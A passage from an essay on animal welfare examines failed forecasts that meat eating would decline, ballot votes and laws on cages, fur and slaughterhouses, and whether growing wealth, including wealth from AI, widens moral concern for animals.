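Later advocates made predictions that people could check. Gregory Sams, the chairman of Realeat, said in 1984 that the move away from meat was "the beginning of very sweeping changes in eating habits". He expected worries about heart disease, ethics and household budgets to drive them. Press' *Britons eating less meat* (1984) reports the Gallup survey behind his claim, in which the number of Britons who had cut down on meat rose from 2 million in 1978 to 19 million in 1983, about a third of the country. But the supply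 of meat per person in Britain rose over the next two decades.

For decades, people have told pollsters that they are eating less meat or want to. In 1990, 43 percent of Britons said they ate less meat than before or none, according to Faunalytics' *Veg\*nism And Meat Avoidance Recent Trends*. The Umweltbundesamt survey found that 54 percent of German meat eaters want to eat less in future. In a YouGov poll described in taz's *Umfrage zum Fleischkonsum* (2026), only a little over a quarter wanted to cut down, and few of those wanted to give up meat.

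Realeat's marketing director went further in 1995. He thought the number of Britons avoiding meat, or at least red meat, could rise from nearly 7 million to 15 million in ten years "at the current rate of growth". But by his own figures the group had grown by about 560,000 in two years, and at that pace it would have reached fewer than 10 million in ten years. Official surveys found little change in the share of vegetarians after that, and in 2025 AHDB reported that 74 percent of Britons didn't avoid any meat, fish or poultry, up two points from the year before.

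Other forecasters expected technology to make animals unnecessary for food, without any change in people's morals or tastes. The French chemist Marcellin Berthelot predicted in 1894 that by 2000 factories would synthesize people's food and farming would disappear. In his essay "Fifty Years Hence" (1931), Winston Churchill called it absurd to grow a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing, and expected people to grow these parts separately "under a suitable medium". His title implies a date of about 1981. In December 2020, almost forty years after that, a restaurant in Singapore became the first to sell cultivated chicken. Cultivated meat is still a negligible part of what people eat.

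The think tank RethinkX predicted in 2019 that the US cattle herd would halve by 2030 and that demand for cattle products would fall by 70 percent. It expected microbes to make proteins in fermentation tanks at a fifth of the price of animal protein, so that food companies would switch ingredients whether or not shoppers cared about cows. The herd has shrunk by about 9 percent, from 94.8 million in January 2019 to 86.2 million in January 2026, its smallest size since 1951. But it shrank because drought and expensive feed led ranchers to sell their breeding cows, and beef prices rose to records because people still wanted beef. The herd would have to lose another 39 million animals in about four years for the forecast to come true.

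Kearney, a consulting firm, interviewed experts the same year and forecast that by 2040 only 40 percent of the world's meat would come from slaughtered animals. Cultivated meat would supply 35 percent and plant-based replacements 25 percent. Kearney expected the whole market to grow by 80 percent in value, so sales of ordinary meat would fall by only about 28 percent. The year 2040 is still fourteen years off, but Kearney also expected plant-based products to have a tenth of the market by 2025, and they had around 1 percent at most.

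Patrick Brown, the biochemist who founded Impossible Foods, wanted to completely replace animals in the food system by 2035. He thought it was hopeless to ask people to eat differently, so his company set out to make a plant-based burger that meat lovers would prefer. The 2035 target was a company mission more than a neutral forecast, but Brown told interviewers he expected to succeed. He stepped down as chief executive in 2022, after American sales of plant-based meat had stopped growing. The world now produces more than 370 million tonnes of meat a year, up from about 340 million in 2019.

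### What the failures have in common

Most of the technological forecasts assumed that animal farming would not improve. While scientists were learning to grow chicken breast on its own, as Churchill had predicted, breeders and farmers made chickens much cheaper. In one experiment, chickens of a commercial breed from 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of a breed from 1957 raised on the same feed. Berthelot was right that chemistry would transform the food supply, but one of its largest contributions was synthetic fertilizer, which helped farmers grow more feed for more animals.

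Forecasters also mistook curiosity for lasting demand. Of the Germans who buy meat alternatives, 69 percent told the agriculture ministry they do so out of curiosity, according to Clean Energy Wire, and the share who regularly buy substitutes for meat or dairy has stayed at about a third since 2020. A new product can sell very well while people are first trying it. Realeat and Impossible Foods had another reason to be optimistic, since they were selling the products they expected to win.

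In 1999 the International Food Policy Research Institute made a more accurate forecast. It predicted that the world would eat 303 million tonnes of meat in 2020, up from 184 million in 1993, mainly because populations and incomes would grow in poorer countries. Consumption grew even more than predicted, and the actual figure was closer to 340 million tonnes.

The record counts against optimistic forecasts whether or not they relied on people changing what they wanted to eat. Thoreau and Realeat expected people to choose differently, for moral or other reasons, and the flat vegetarian shares are strong evidence against any forecast of that kind. Berthelot, Churchill, RethinkX, Kearney and Brown expected shoppers to keep wanting the same things, and their forecasts have done no better so far.

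Still, the technological forecasts failed because they assumed that someone would soon sell a substitute as good as meat for less money, and nobody has done so on a large scale. Their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. It is much weaker evidence of what people would do if such a substitute arrived, and AI might make it arrive sooner.

None of these forecasts relied mainly on government action, either. Americans gave up smoking in large numbers while states taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in offices and restaurants. Smoking is an easier case than meat because quitting benefits the smoker's own health, but the decline did not depend on individual decisions alone.

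## Votes, laws and markets when protecting animals costs something

Americans restricted smoking by law, and many tell pollsters they would go further for farm animals and support outright bans. For the Sentience Institute's *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, Anthis (2017) polled 1,094 US adults. Of those with an opinion, 49 percent supported a ban on factory farming, 47 percent a ban on slaughterhouses, and 33 percent a ban on all animal farming. Anthis had expected between 15 and 42 percent to support the slaughterhouse ban.

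If people meant this, economic convenience would have little influence on them, because closing the slaughterhouses would end nearly all meat production. But more than 97 percent of the same people agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, so almost everyone who supported the ban must have agreed with that too.

Norwood and Murray of Oklahoma State University got a similar result in 2018 and then asked the ban's supporters whether they had known they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses. According to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, 27 percent said no, and leaving them out cut support from 47 to 34 percent. Even 34 percent may be too high, since people don't like to admit agreeing to something they hadn't understood.

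Rethink Priorities, a research group, then described the ban as a proposal before Congress and gave an argument on each side. Support was 20 percent among 350 people who only had to answer, and 8 percent among 350 who also had to explain their answer. In a larger survey of 2,698 people, who all had to explain their answers, 16 percent supported the ban and 68 percent opposed it. The effect of having to explain is uncertain, because the first survey's figures were closer together before weighting, at 16.5 and 11.5 percent. The drop from more than 40 percent to 20 or less is much larger and probably came from asking about a specific law. The wording may have exaggerated that drop, though, because the argument given for the ban was that killing animals is wrong, which most meat eaters reject. An argument about cruelty might have kept more of their support.

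People who want animals treated well and also want to eat meat would give all of these answers. They think of a slaughterhouse as a place where animals suffer, and they oppose it until someone points out what they would have to give up. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) lists five repeats of the original survey, two of which found 45 and 49 percent support for the ban. The answers are therefore stable, but repeating the question can't show what people mean by them.

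### Five binding votes

A vote that becomes law is a better test, because voters hear from both sides and have to live with the result. In 2016 Massachusetts voted on whether to ban the sale of eggs, veal and pork from animals without room to lie down, stand up, extend their limbs or turn around (Ballotpedia, *Massachusetts Question 3, Minimum Size Requirements for Farm Animal Containment (2016)*). In the official count, nearly 78 percent voted yes (Wikipedia, *2016 Massachusetts Question 3*).

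The yes campaign, Citizens for Farm Animal Protection, put the cost at 1 to 2 cents an egg in its leaflet *Question 3 Makes Economic Sense for Massachusetts*. Opponents said that a similar law in California had added 49 cents to the price of a dozen, according to CISA's *Question 3 Would Phase Out ‘Extreme’ Confinement of Farm Animals*. For a household that buys a dozen eggs a week, the two sides' figures imply an added cost of roughly $6 to $25 a year.

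Two years later, California voted on Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens and sets similar rules for pork and veal. *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley 2026) reports that 63 percent voted yes, although cage-free eggs cost about $1 more a dozen at the time. The same household would pay about $50 more a year.

Swiss voters faced a much larger demand in September 2022. The initiative would have added a ban on factory farming to the constitution and held every farm to at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the country's main organic label. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. The initiative also covered imports, and the Swiss government told voters in *Factory Farming Initiative* that this would breach trade agreements and raise food prices. An opponent quoted in Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price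 crisis* (2022) predicted that animal products would cost 20 to 40 percent more. The initiative failed, with 37.1 percent in favor, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office.

Naoki Peter, co-president of Sentience Politics, which launched the initiative, reports that 44 percent of women and 30 percent of men voted for it. Support was 43 percent among people under 30 and 27 percent among those 70 or older. In nearly all the cities, a majority voted in favor.

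In November 2024, Denver voted on whether to ban slaughterhouses in the city. It had only one, a lamb plant with more than 160 workers, and 64 percent of voters voted against the ban, according to Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*. The National Provisioner's *Denver voters reject ordinance banning slaughterhouses* cites a university study that estimated the ban could cost the local economy up to $861 million.

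On the same day, Sonoma County, California, rejected Measure J, which would have banned large animal farms. Dusseault (2024), in *Sonoma County measure to ban animal farms*, reports that 85 percent voted no. Both parties and every city council in the county had opposed it. Ag Alert's *Sonoma County farmers celebrate Measure J defeat* cites an estimated loss of $259 million and 700 jobs, but that estimate assumes that all the county's dairy and poultry production would end, and the measure covered only the larger farms.

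A still broader proposal in Oregon would have outlawed hunting, fishing and breeding cattle, but it failed to get enough valid signatures for the 2026 ballot (VanderHart, 2026, *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*).

### Why cage bans pass and bans on industries fail

The cost to voters explains much of this. A cage ban lets people go on eating eggs for a little more money. The Swiss initiative would have raised the price of nearly every animal product, and voters rejected it. Switzerland had already taken the cheaper step of ending battery cages, which resulted from an animal protection law that more than 80 percent of voters approved in 1978.

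Votes also depend on who else pays. Massachusetts had very few farms that kept hens in cages, and California buys most of its pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their barns had no vote. In Denver and Sonoma County, the workers and farmers who stood to lose were the voters' neighbors. An opponent of Measure J quoted in NorthBay biz's *Lessons from ‘J’ school* knew people who had signed the petition for it but voted against it when they realized it could shut down small farms.

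But these local votes are weak evidence that people don't care about animals. If Denver had closed its plant, ranchers would have sent most of the lambs to be killed elsewhere, so even a voter who cared a great deal about lambs could see no reason to put 160 people out of work. California's law avoids this problem because it applies to products sold in the state, wherever the animals lived. The Swiss initiative would also have applied to imports, so its defeat is better evidence that higher prices or sweeping change deter voters.

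Cost doesn't explain some votes. Denver also rejected a ban on selling new fur, by 58 to 42 percent in the early count given by Axios' *Election results* (2024), though few people there buy fur coats. Colorado voters that day also rejected a ban on hunting mountain lions, which hardly any of them hunt. People may have objected to activists telling others how to live, as the survey answers about personal choice suggest. In 2022, by contrast, 48 percent of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses in the city. The group behind that measure objected to having slaughter nearby, but not to slaughter itself.

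Campaigns matter as well. Peter's group thinks it lost partly because its opponents had far more money and it had too few allies among farmers. It also wonders whether a shorter list of demands would have done better. With so many things affecting the results, five votes in four places are too few to estimate how many votes a reform loses for each percentage point it adds to prices.

### Voting for eggs they do not buy

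Only about 25 percent of Californian egg buyers were choosing cage-free eggs when the state voted to ban the rest, according to Woolley. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) puts the cage-free share at 14 percent of the eggs eaten. Economists call the difference between how people vote and what they buy the vote-buy gap.

The gap between votes and purchases could simply reflect differences between voters and shoppers, since vegans vote but don't buy eggs. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having the same people do both, with real money at stake. Each person could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Then they voted, in groups of about five or fifty, on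 whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. About 80 percent of those who had chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

Ignorance explains part of the gap. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop?* that people who saw clear information about the eggs behaved somewhat more consistently, but the share who voted for the ban was still 15 to 20 points higher than the share of purchased snacks that were cage-free. Price mattered too. After the ban passed, 22 to 43 percent of the people who had bought a cookie bought nothing, depending on the version of the experiment.

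Vukina and colleagues think the main reason is that a ban binds everyone. In their model, a person dislikes every carton of caged eggs that anybody buys. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $1 more a carton, and she and a thousand other people each buy one carton of caged eggs. If she switches alone, she pays $1 more to replace one carton, so she does it only if that is worth at least $1 to her. A ban would replace all 1,001 cartons and cost her the same $1, so she should vote for it even if replacing each carton is worth only a tenth of a cent to her.

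The shopper who votes to ban cages but buys eggs from caged hens could be reasoning this way. If so, she may care only very slightly about each hen and still vote yes, if there are enough hens.

However, the model predicts a wider gap in larger groups, and Paul and colleagues found a wider gap in the small groups. Lusk concludes that nobody has a good explanation yet, and that people may want different things as voters than as shoppers. Results from fifty people choosing cookies don't refute the model for a state of 40 million, but this experiment is the only direct test of the model here, and its result contradicts the prediction.

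One vote among millions almost never decides the result, so people may vote for hens because they can enjoy being generous without expecting to pay for it. If that were the only reason, the price of eggs shouldn't affect how they vote. Woolley compared 19,061 California precincts and at first found no effect of price, but places where people care more about hens may also have different egg prices. When Woolley used only price differences that came from how store chains stock their shelves, voters who stood to pay more were less likely to vote yes.

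From this, Woolley estimates that the median voter would pay about $20 a year for Proposition 12, about $17 for better conditions for hens in general and less than $3 for the eggs the voter eats. These sums depend on the model, which predicts a yes vote of 64 percent, close to the real result. That match is weak confirmation because Woolley fitted the model to the precinct votes. The response to price is better evidence that people knew the ban would cost them something.

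People do sometimes pay to protect animals. They are willing to do more collectively than sales figures suggest, but less than polls about banning slaughterhouses suggest. But $20 a year is a far smaller share of income than Britain gave up to end the slave trade and slavery, and it gives hens more room without sparing them from slaughter.

### Laws on fur, whales and cages

If countries decide by convenience, we would expect them to ban a use of animals when their own industry is small. Fur farming roughly fits this pattern. Britain banned it in 2000, when about a dozen mink farms were left, and Austria's last fur farm had closed before its national ban. China, the world's largest producer, still allows it, as does Finland, Europe's largest producer of fox fur. Denmark, long the largest producer of mink, killed its entire stock in 2020 for fear of a coronavirus mutation, then let farmers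 start again in 2023, though few did.

The Netherlands is the clearest exception. Its parliament voted in 2012 to end mink farming, when the country was among the world's largest producers and pelt prices were near record highs. Farmers had until 2024 to stop, but the government closed the farms three years early because of the pandemic. Poland, by then Europe's largest remaining producer, followed in December 2025 with a ban that compensates farmers and takes full effect at the end of 2033. Both countries exported most of their fur, so their parliaments could ban a large industry on moral grounds while ordinary voters gave up almost nothing.

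By the time governments acted to stop commercial whaling, it had few customers left. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend it from the 1985–86 season. Most of the 25 had no whaling industry, and four countries that did, Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union, voted against. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. Profit explains the 1982 votes better than it explains why these countries still chose to hunt whales. Japanese people now eat around 1 percent as much whale meat as in the early 1960s, and their government subsidizes the hunt, which seems to continue out of habit and national pride.

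Cages are harder to ban because nearly everyone eats eggs. In 1999 the European Union decided to ban barren battery cages from 2012, but it still allows larger cages with perches and nest boxes, which hold nearly four in ten of its hens. After 1.4 million people signed an initiative against cages, the European Commission promised in 2021 that by 2023 it would propose ending their use. It missed that date and rescheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. In Britain, where only about a fifth of hens are still in cages, the government proposed in January 2026 to phase them out by 2032. Supermarkets there had already switched most of their eggs to cage-free, so the ban would mainly complete that change.

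Some American states have relaxed laws protecting hens when eggs were expensive or about to run short. Massachusetts reduced the space its law required for some hens in December 2021, days before a shortage of legal eggs would have begun. Nevada suspended its cage-free rule for up to 120 days in 2025, after bird flu drove egg prices to records.

The pork industry has tried to overturn Proposition 12. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, so the industry turned to Congress, where members have proposed bills for more than a decade to stop states from setting standards for farms in other states. None of the bills introduced through 2025 became law, but the House Agriculture Committee included a version in the farm bill it approved in March 2026. Recent versions leave out eggs. More than 40 percent of American hens now live outside cages, and farmers who have paid for new barns have little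 reason to let competitors return to cheaper housing. Once an industry has paid for a reform, its financial interests can help keep the reform in place.

### Horses, whale oil and cheaper substitutes

Some uses of animals have declined without any law or change in moral attitudes. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Reformers had campaigned against the beating and overworking of horses since the 1860s, but people stopped using the animals because cars, trucks and tractors did the work better. Animal advocates often cite this example to argue for investing in cultivated meat.

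Rouk, an animal advocate who writes about technology, accepts the story but adds that the trucks which replaced horses also carried animals to distant slaughterhouses, and that car factory methods helped industrialize farming. The engine probably harmed more animals than it helped.

Whale oil is a weaker example of a cheaper substitute protecting animals than people suppose, because other uses of whales grew far beyond lighting after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps. Kerosene began to undercut whale oil in the 1850s, and the American whaling fleet shrank. But the sociologist Richard York argues that petroleum did not save the whales. Engines later let ships catch species that had been too fast for sailors, and chemists learned to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, with the largest catches in the 1960s, and catches fell mainly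 because there were too few whales left.

### Whether a convenient ending changes attitudes

The 2022 forum essay *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming* argues that people can end factory farming for moral reasons only while it still exists. If they stop because a substitute is tastier, healthier and cheaper, they will have shown only that they give up harming animals when it no longer benefits them. People still race horses for sport and gambling, for example, because nobody had to decide that using them was wrong. The essay also lists uses of animals that better meat substitutes wouldn't end, such as experiments, fur and medical supplies, and describes hypothetical farms that raise insects to make computer parts. If people believed that the moral problem was already solved, they might let such farms grow very large.

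Commenters replied that people who eat meat have a motive to believe that eating it is fine. Once they stop, they can admit that animals matter without accusing themselves. One commenter doubted that it was ever easier to persuade people to care about horses before cars replaced them. These replies changed the essayist's conclusion. The essayist now recommends speeding up the substitutes and putting most of the effort into moral persuasion once people eat about a fifth of the animal products they eat today.

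The history of horses and whales suggests that people care about animals more readily once they stop using them, but that this concern mostly doesn't extend to animals they still use. In 1998 California voters banned the slaughter of horses for human food, with about 59 percent in favor, decades after most of them had stopped depending on horses. The campaign to save the whales was strongest in the 1970s, in countries that had little or no whaling left. After the horse vote, Californians went on eating beef, and the state's racetracks stayed open.

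No one has tested how firm this concern is either, because horse meat and whale oil have never become valuable again in the countries that gave them up. Some whale populations have recovered enough to hunt, and most of those countries still don't hunt them, but holding back costs them almost nothing.

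## Comparisons across countries: does prosperity widen moral concern?

When Californians banned the slaughter of horses for food, they no longer needed horses for work and had plenty of other meat. Some theorists of moral change generalize from cases like this, arguing that people extend their concern more widely once they feel safe and well fed. If they are right, people in richer countries will tend to care about more kinds of beings, and an AI boom that ended poverty might do more for animals than moral argument has.

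### Why security might widen concern

In 1970 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started asking Western Europeans which of four goals mattered most for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government or protecting free speech. People who had grown up with war and hunger tended to pick order and stable prices, while those who had grown up in the postwar boom more often picked free speech and a say in government. Inglehart concluded that people care most about whatever was scarce when they were young. He argued that a generation raised with enough food and safety cares more about freedom, tolerance and the environment, and that its values gradually replace those of its parents.

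The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth affects people's moral attitudes more than wealth does. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbors. When incomes rise, nearly everyone is better off than before and worries less about how they compare with their neighbors, which makes them more tolerant and generous. When incomes stagnate, people can feel successful only by staying ahead of somebody else, so even people in a rich country can become less tolerant and generous. Friedman admits that the Great Depression doesn't fit this pattern, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal.

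The long American boom after the Second World War fits his theory, at least for humans, since it produced the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But in the same decades farmers moved most of the country's chickens into crowded sheds and cages. A 1958 federal law required meatpackers who sold to the government to stun cattle, pigs and sheep before slaughter, but did not cover chickens.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give an evolutionary explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think human morality responds to signs of threat, much as some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they detect predators nearby. On their account, people who sense disease, violence or competition for food exclude outsiders, and people who sense none of these are freer to include them. The threat doesn't have to be real. A politician can narrow voters' moral concern by persuading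 them that migrants carry disease, even if no one is ill.

This account doesn't fit animals well. Fear may explain why ranchers hate wolves, but it doesn't explain why farmers keep hens in cages. Greater security would remove one reason for hostility to some wild animals, but farmers would still have the same reasons for using cages.

### What surveys have found

Inglehart helped found the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since 1981. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought, the main trend is that people tend to become less traditional and more secular as countries industrialize, and to put less emphasis on survival and more on self-expression as knowledge work replaces factory work.

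The trend is not universal. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* describes a study of 76 countries in which rich Western countries have become less like the rest of the world. Decades ago, Australians and Pakistanis disapproved of divorce and disobedient children to about the same degree. Australians have since become more accepting of both, while Pakistanis have become stricter even though Pakistan also grew richer. The World Values Survey has very few questions about animals, so it can support only the general idea that security changes values.

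For a more direct test, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, asked 6,665 university students in 36 countries to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, within or outside a set of nested circles. Each entity scored from 0 (outside all the circles) to 3 (in the innermost), so totals could range from 0 to 90. The average total was 46.

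Students in richer countries did not score higher. Neither national income, democracy, the murder rate nor a broader index of prosperity predicted the scores. The estimated effect of income was about half a point out of 90, in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, and too small to distinguish from chance. Because the analysis included income, prosperity and democracy together, and these usually rise together, it could have missed an effect they share. But any such effect must be small, because differences between countries made up only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. Two students at the same university typically differed almost as much as two students from different countries.

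Within a country, students who trusted other people more tended to have wider moral circles, but countries with more trusting students did not reliably have wider circles on average. Students who thought the gap between rich and poor was large had slightly narrower moral circles than their compatriots, while a country's actual inequality made no measurable difference.

These results count against a strong link between wealth and moral concern, but they can't rule out a link for animals. Students in poor countries are usually better off than most of their compatriots, which would hide some of the effect of national poverty. Animals made up only two of the ten categories in the score, so a student could score high by caring about foreigners and forests but not pigs. Students also didn't have to give anything up to place pigs in the innermost circle.

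Comparisons between American states fit the theory better. In *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020), Manfredo, Teel and colleagues surveyed 43,949 US residents and distinguished people with "domination" values, who think wildlife is mainly for humans to use, from people with "mutualism" values, who see wild animals as part of their community and deserving of care. States with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers had more mutualists, and residents of states with more mutualists were less willing to kill wolves.

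The differences are large on some questions. According to Ohio State University's *What do Americans think about wildlife?*, nearly 60 percent of people in states such as Wyoming and Mississippi would kill coyotes that attack pets, compared with about 30 percent in states such as California and Massachusetts. Attitudes are also changing. Ensia reports that between 2004 and 2018 the number of traditionalists, who hold strong domination values, fell by about 6 percent across 19 western states, while the number of mutualists rose by about 5 percent.

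*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* describes the change in attitudes toward wildlife as a by-product of modern life, and rejects the explanation that people changed their minds because they saw wildlife disappearing. Richer, urban people have less direct contact with wild animals. *Listen to Us* adds that Manfredo's group found a strong association between mutualism and the habit of seeing human qualities in animals, which may come partly from living with pets.

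Concern for wildlife can help animals even if it is a by-product, but it may depend on how little city people lose by protecting wildlife. A rancher who lets wolves live loses calves to them, a problem an accountant in Boston doesn't have. The animals city people use are also mostly not the ones they have learned to care about, since they eat far more chicken than venison.

### Income, meat and the law

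Countries nearly always eat more meat as they get richer, at least until they become very rich. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) reports that the average person in China ate almost 19 times as much meat in 2021 as in 1961. South Korea's meat supply grew tenfold between 1961 and 2000, according to *Will farm animals always suffer?* (Works in Progress, 2026).

Farms also change as incomes rise. The same article estimates that chicken farming starts to industrialize when average income reaches about $1,000 a year, and that by $10,000 most chickens live in battery cages. Above $30,000, farmers keep almost all pigs in warehouses. China now has a 26-story pig farm in Ezhou. Together with a second tower, it produces more than a million pigs a year.

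In *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, Holst and Martens found that a country's income did not significantly predict how strict its animal protection rules were once they took account of politics. Democratic countries and those with more animal protection groups had stricter rules. The study covered 48 countries and used the A to G grades that the campaign group World Animal Protection gave to each country's rules. These grades measure policy, not how animals live, and the groups may be partly a result of public concern rather than a cause of the laws. Still, the link between these groups and stricter rules fits the history of British abolition, in which organized minorities turned widespread disapproval into law.

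Equality may matter more than average income. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarizes research by the zoologist Michael Morris, who found that people in more equal rich countries ate less meat and had stricter animal protection rules. The link between equality and stricter rules did not hold among US states. Morris also accepted, as Holst and Martens note, that some countries may be fairer in general, to both poor people and animals.

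### A curve that might turn down

*Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?* (Frank, 2008) proposed that harm to animals might rise and then fall as countries grow richer. Once people have enough to eat, they might spend some of their extra money on treating animals better, or on research into substitutes for meat. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows it as countries develop. London's air pollution followed the same pattern, worsening for most of the nineteenth century and then falling greatly as Britain became richer still.

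Frank found mixed evidence across farming, laboratories, fur and pets. The evidence for improvement was strongest for pets, and he found no similar decline in harm to farm animals. Holst and Martens describe a later test in Finland, where income per person roughly doubled between 1975 and 2008 but the number of farm animals slaughtered each year did not fall.

Some later evidence is more encouraging. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* follows 79 countries from 1991 to 2018 and finds that protein intake from meat peaks at an income of about $43,000 per person. Earlier studies put the peak at similar or somewhat higher incomes. Fewer than one in ten observations came from countries that rich, so most of the world would eat more meat for a long time before eating less.

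The peak also depends on the method. The analysis fits a curve of the form

meat protein = a + b × income − c × income²

where a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. With b and c positive, this curve must turn down somewhere, at an income of b ÷ 2c. If people's appetite for meat merely levels off as they get rich, the formula can still produce a peak near or beyond the edge of the data. Countries also differed a great deal. The spread in c between them was more than twice its average value, which implies that in many countries meat eating was not bending downward at all.

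Counting animals instead of grams puts the peak at a much higher income. *A Beef with Growth?*, a bachelor's thesis by Olsson and Alexandrie (2019), calculated how many years in total farmed land animals live to supply one person's food for a year. This figure rises when people replace beef with chicken, even if they eat no more meat. In data from 155 countries, the estimated turning points ranged from $66,539 to $115,544 per person, and a curve that kept rising at a slowing rate fitted better than one that turned down.

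In that better-fitting version, doubling a country's income adds at most about 150 days of animal life per person each year, mostly from chickens. (The thesis reports that a 1 percent rise in income adds 112 to 216 days, but its equation gives one or two.) These figures leave out fish and measure how long animals live on farms, not how badly farmers treat them.

Works in Progress reports more hopeful evidence about treatment. Almost all of Sweden's hens were out of cages by 2025 without a legal ban, because retailers and shoppers rejected caged eggs. New Zealand has banned battery cages and eats less meat than it used to, so total farm animal suffering there may already be falling. But Japan, South Korea and the United States are about as rich and have done less, so income alone can't explain the difference.

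The comparison with pollution also suggests why farm animals might have to wait longer. Rich Londoners breathed the same smoke as everybody else, so they had a selfish reason to clean it up. Countries have been much slower to cut harms that fall on others. Australia and the United States, for example, are rich but remain among the largest emitters of carbon dioxide. Nearly all the harm of a battery cage falls on the hens. Cleaner air also depended on workable substitutes for coal, and meat eaters don't have an equivalent yet. Works in Progress found only one cultivated meat product on sale in supermarkets, which was 3 percent chicken cells and cost about ten times as much as ordinary chicken.

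### How concern and harm can rise together

Hannah McKay, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made the same general point in the online discussion recorded in Tremlett's *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)* (2026). Wealthy societies industrialized animal farming while reporting more concern for animals. This can happen even if many people act on their concern, so it isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

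Works in Progress reports that the average German diet required about ten animals a year in 1980. By 2022 Germans ate a fifth less meat, but their diet required about 20 animals, including 14 chickens and six farmed fish, because they had replaced red meat with smaller animals. Separately, surveys of Europeans found that 42 percent of the poorest fifth would pay more for products from better-treated animals, compared with 72 percent of the richest fifth.

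Suppose that as a country grows richer, its people go from eating ten animals each to eating twenty, and the share willing to pay for better treatment rises from 42 to 72 percent. If everyone who is willing pays, and all the animals they eat live better as a result, the number of badly treated animals per person barely changes, from 5.8 to 5.6. If only half of the willing people pay, the number rises by more than 60 percent, from 7.9 to 12.8, even though concern for animals has grown.

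The surveys also suggest that wealth doesn't create the concern. According to Works in Progress, 70 to 90 percent of people say that farm animals can suffer and that their welfare matters, in poor countries such as Sudan as well as rich ones such as Singapore. The share who say they would pay to act on this concern varies with income. This gives some support to the expectation that abundance will protect animals, because people would not have to acquire new values first.

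### Whether AI-made wealth would be different

AI could help the world reach these turning points much sooner. World average income is roughly $20,000 per person. At 2 percent growth a year, it would take about ninety years to pass the highest turning point that Olsson and Alexandrie estimated. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, it would take about nineteen years.

All three theories give some reason for optimism about such a world. Inglehart would expect children who had never known scarcity to hold more generous values. On Friedman's account, very fast growth should make people more tolerant while it lasts. If AI also ended hunger and most disease, it would remove several of the threats that Buchanan and Powell think make people band together against outsiders. Protecting animals might also become so cheap that a committed minority could do it.

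But these predictions extend the curves far beyond the incomes in the data. The best available guide to behavior at those incomes is probably how rich people behave today, and it isn't encouraging. Olsson and Alexandrie report that, in the American studies Frank reviewed, people with higher incomes ate more meat, with no sign of an income at which they began to eat less. However, rich people today lack a perfect substitute for meat, and AI might give them one.

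MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the value trends would continue, partly because liberal values may depend on an economy that needs educated workers. A company that needs programmers has to educate them, listen to them and let them make decisions, and people who work this way may come to expect the same respect for others. Once AI does the programming, nobody has to treat humans well to get the software. Security might therefore keep rising while the need for educated workers, which also supports generous values, disappears. The surveys can't separate these two influences, because every wealthy country they cover has had either an economy that needs human workers or something scarce to sell, such as oil.

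Protecting animals through politics could become harder for the same reason. If democracy and campaign groups do more for animals than income does, as Holst and Martens found, animals depend on ordinary people keeping some power over their governments, and workers have less of that power when they can no longer strike.

Abundance also can't give everybody a higher rank than their neighbors. If people still compete for status when all ordinary goods are cheap, they will compete over things that remain scarce or that machines can't convincingly copy. These could include meat from real animals, racehorses, fur and private hunting land. This demand would probably involve far fewer animals than factory farming does now, but cheaper substitutes wouldn't reduce it, because people would want the real thing partly for its high price.

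New threats could replace the old ones. A woman who loses her job to AI might live better than before on a government payment and still feel that society doesn't need her. Governments might fear each other's AI systems more than they now fear each other's armies. On Buchanan and Powell's account, people respond to the dangers they perceive, so they could grow richer without feeling safer.

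## Psychological studies of speciesism: fixed bias or learned attitude?

If neither wealth nor security reliably makes people value animals more, one possible reason is that putting humans first is part of human nature. Another is that people learn it while growing up, in which case a society could stop teaching it. Reflection may be more likely to change a learned attitude than one people would develop under any upbringing. Psychologists have begun to distinguish between these possibilities by asking adults and children which lives they would save.

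### Measuring speciesism

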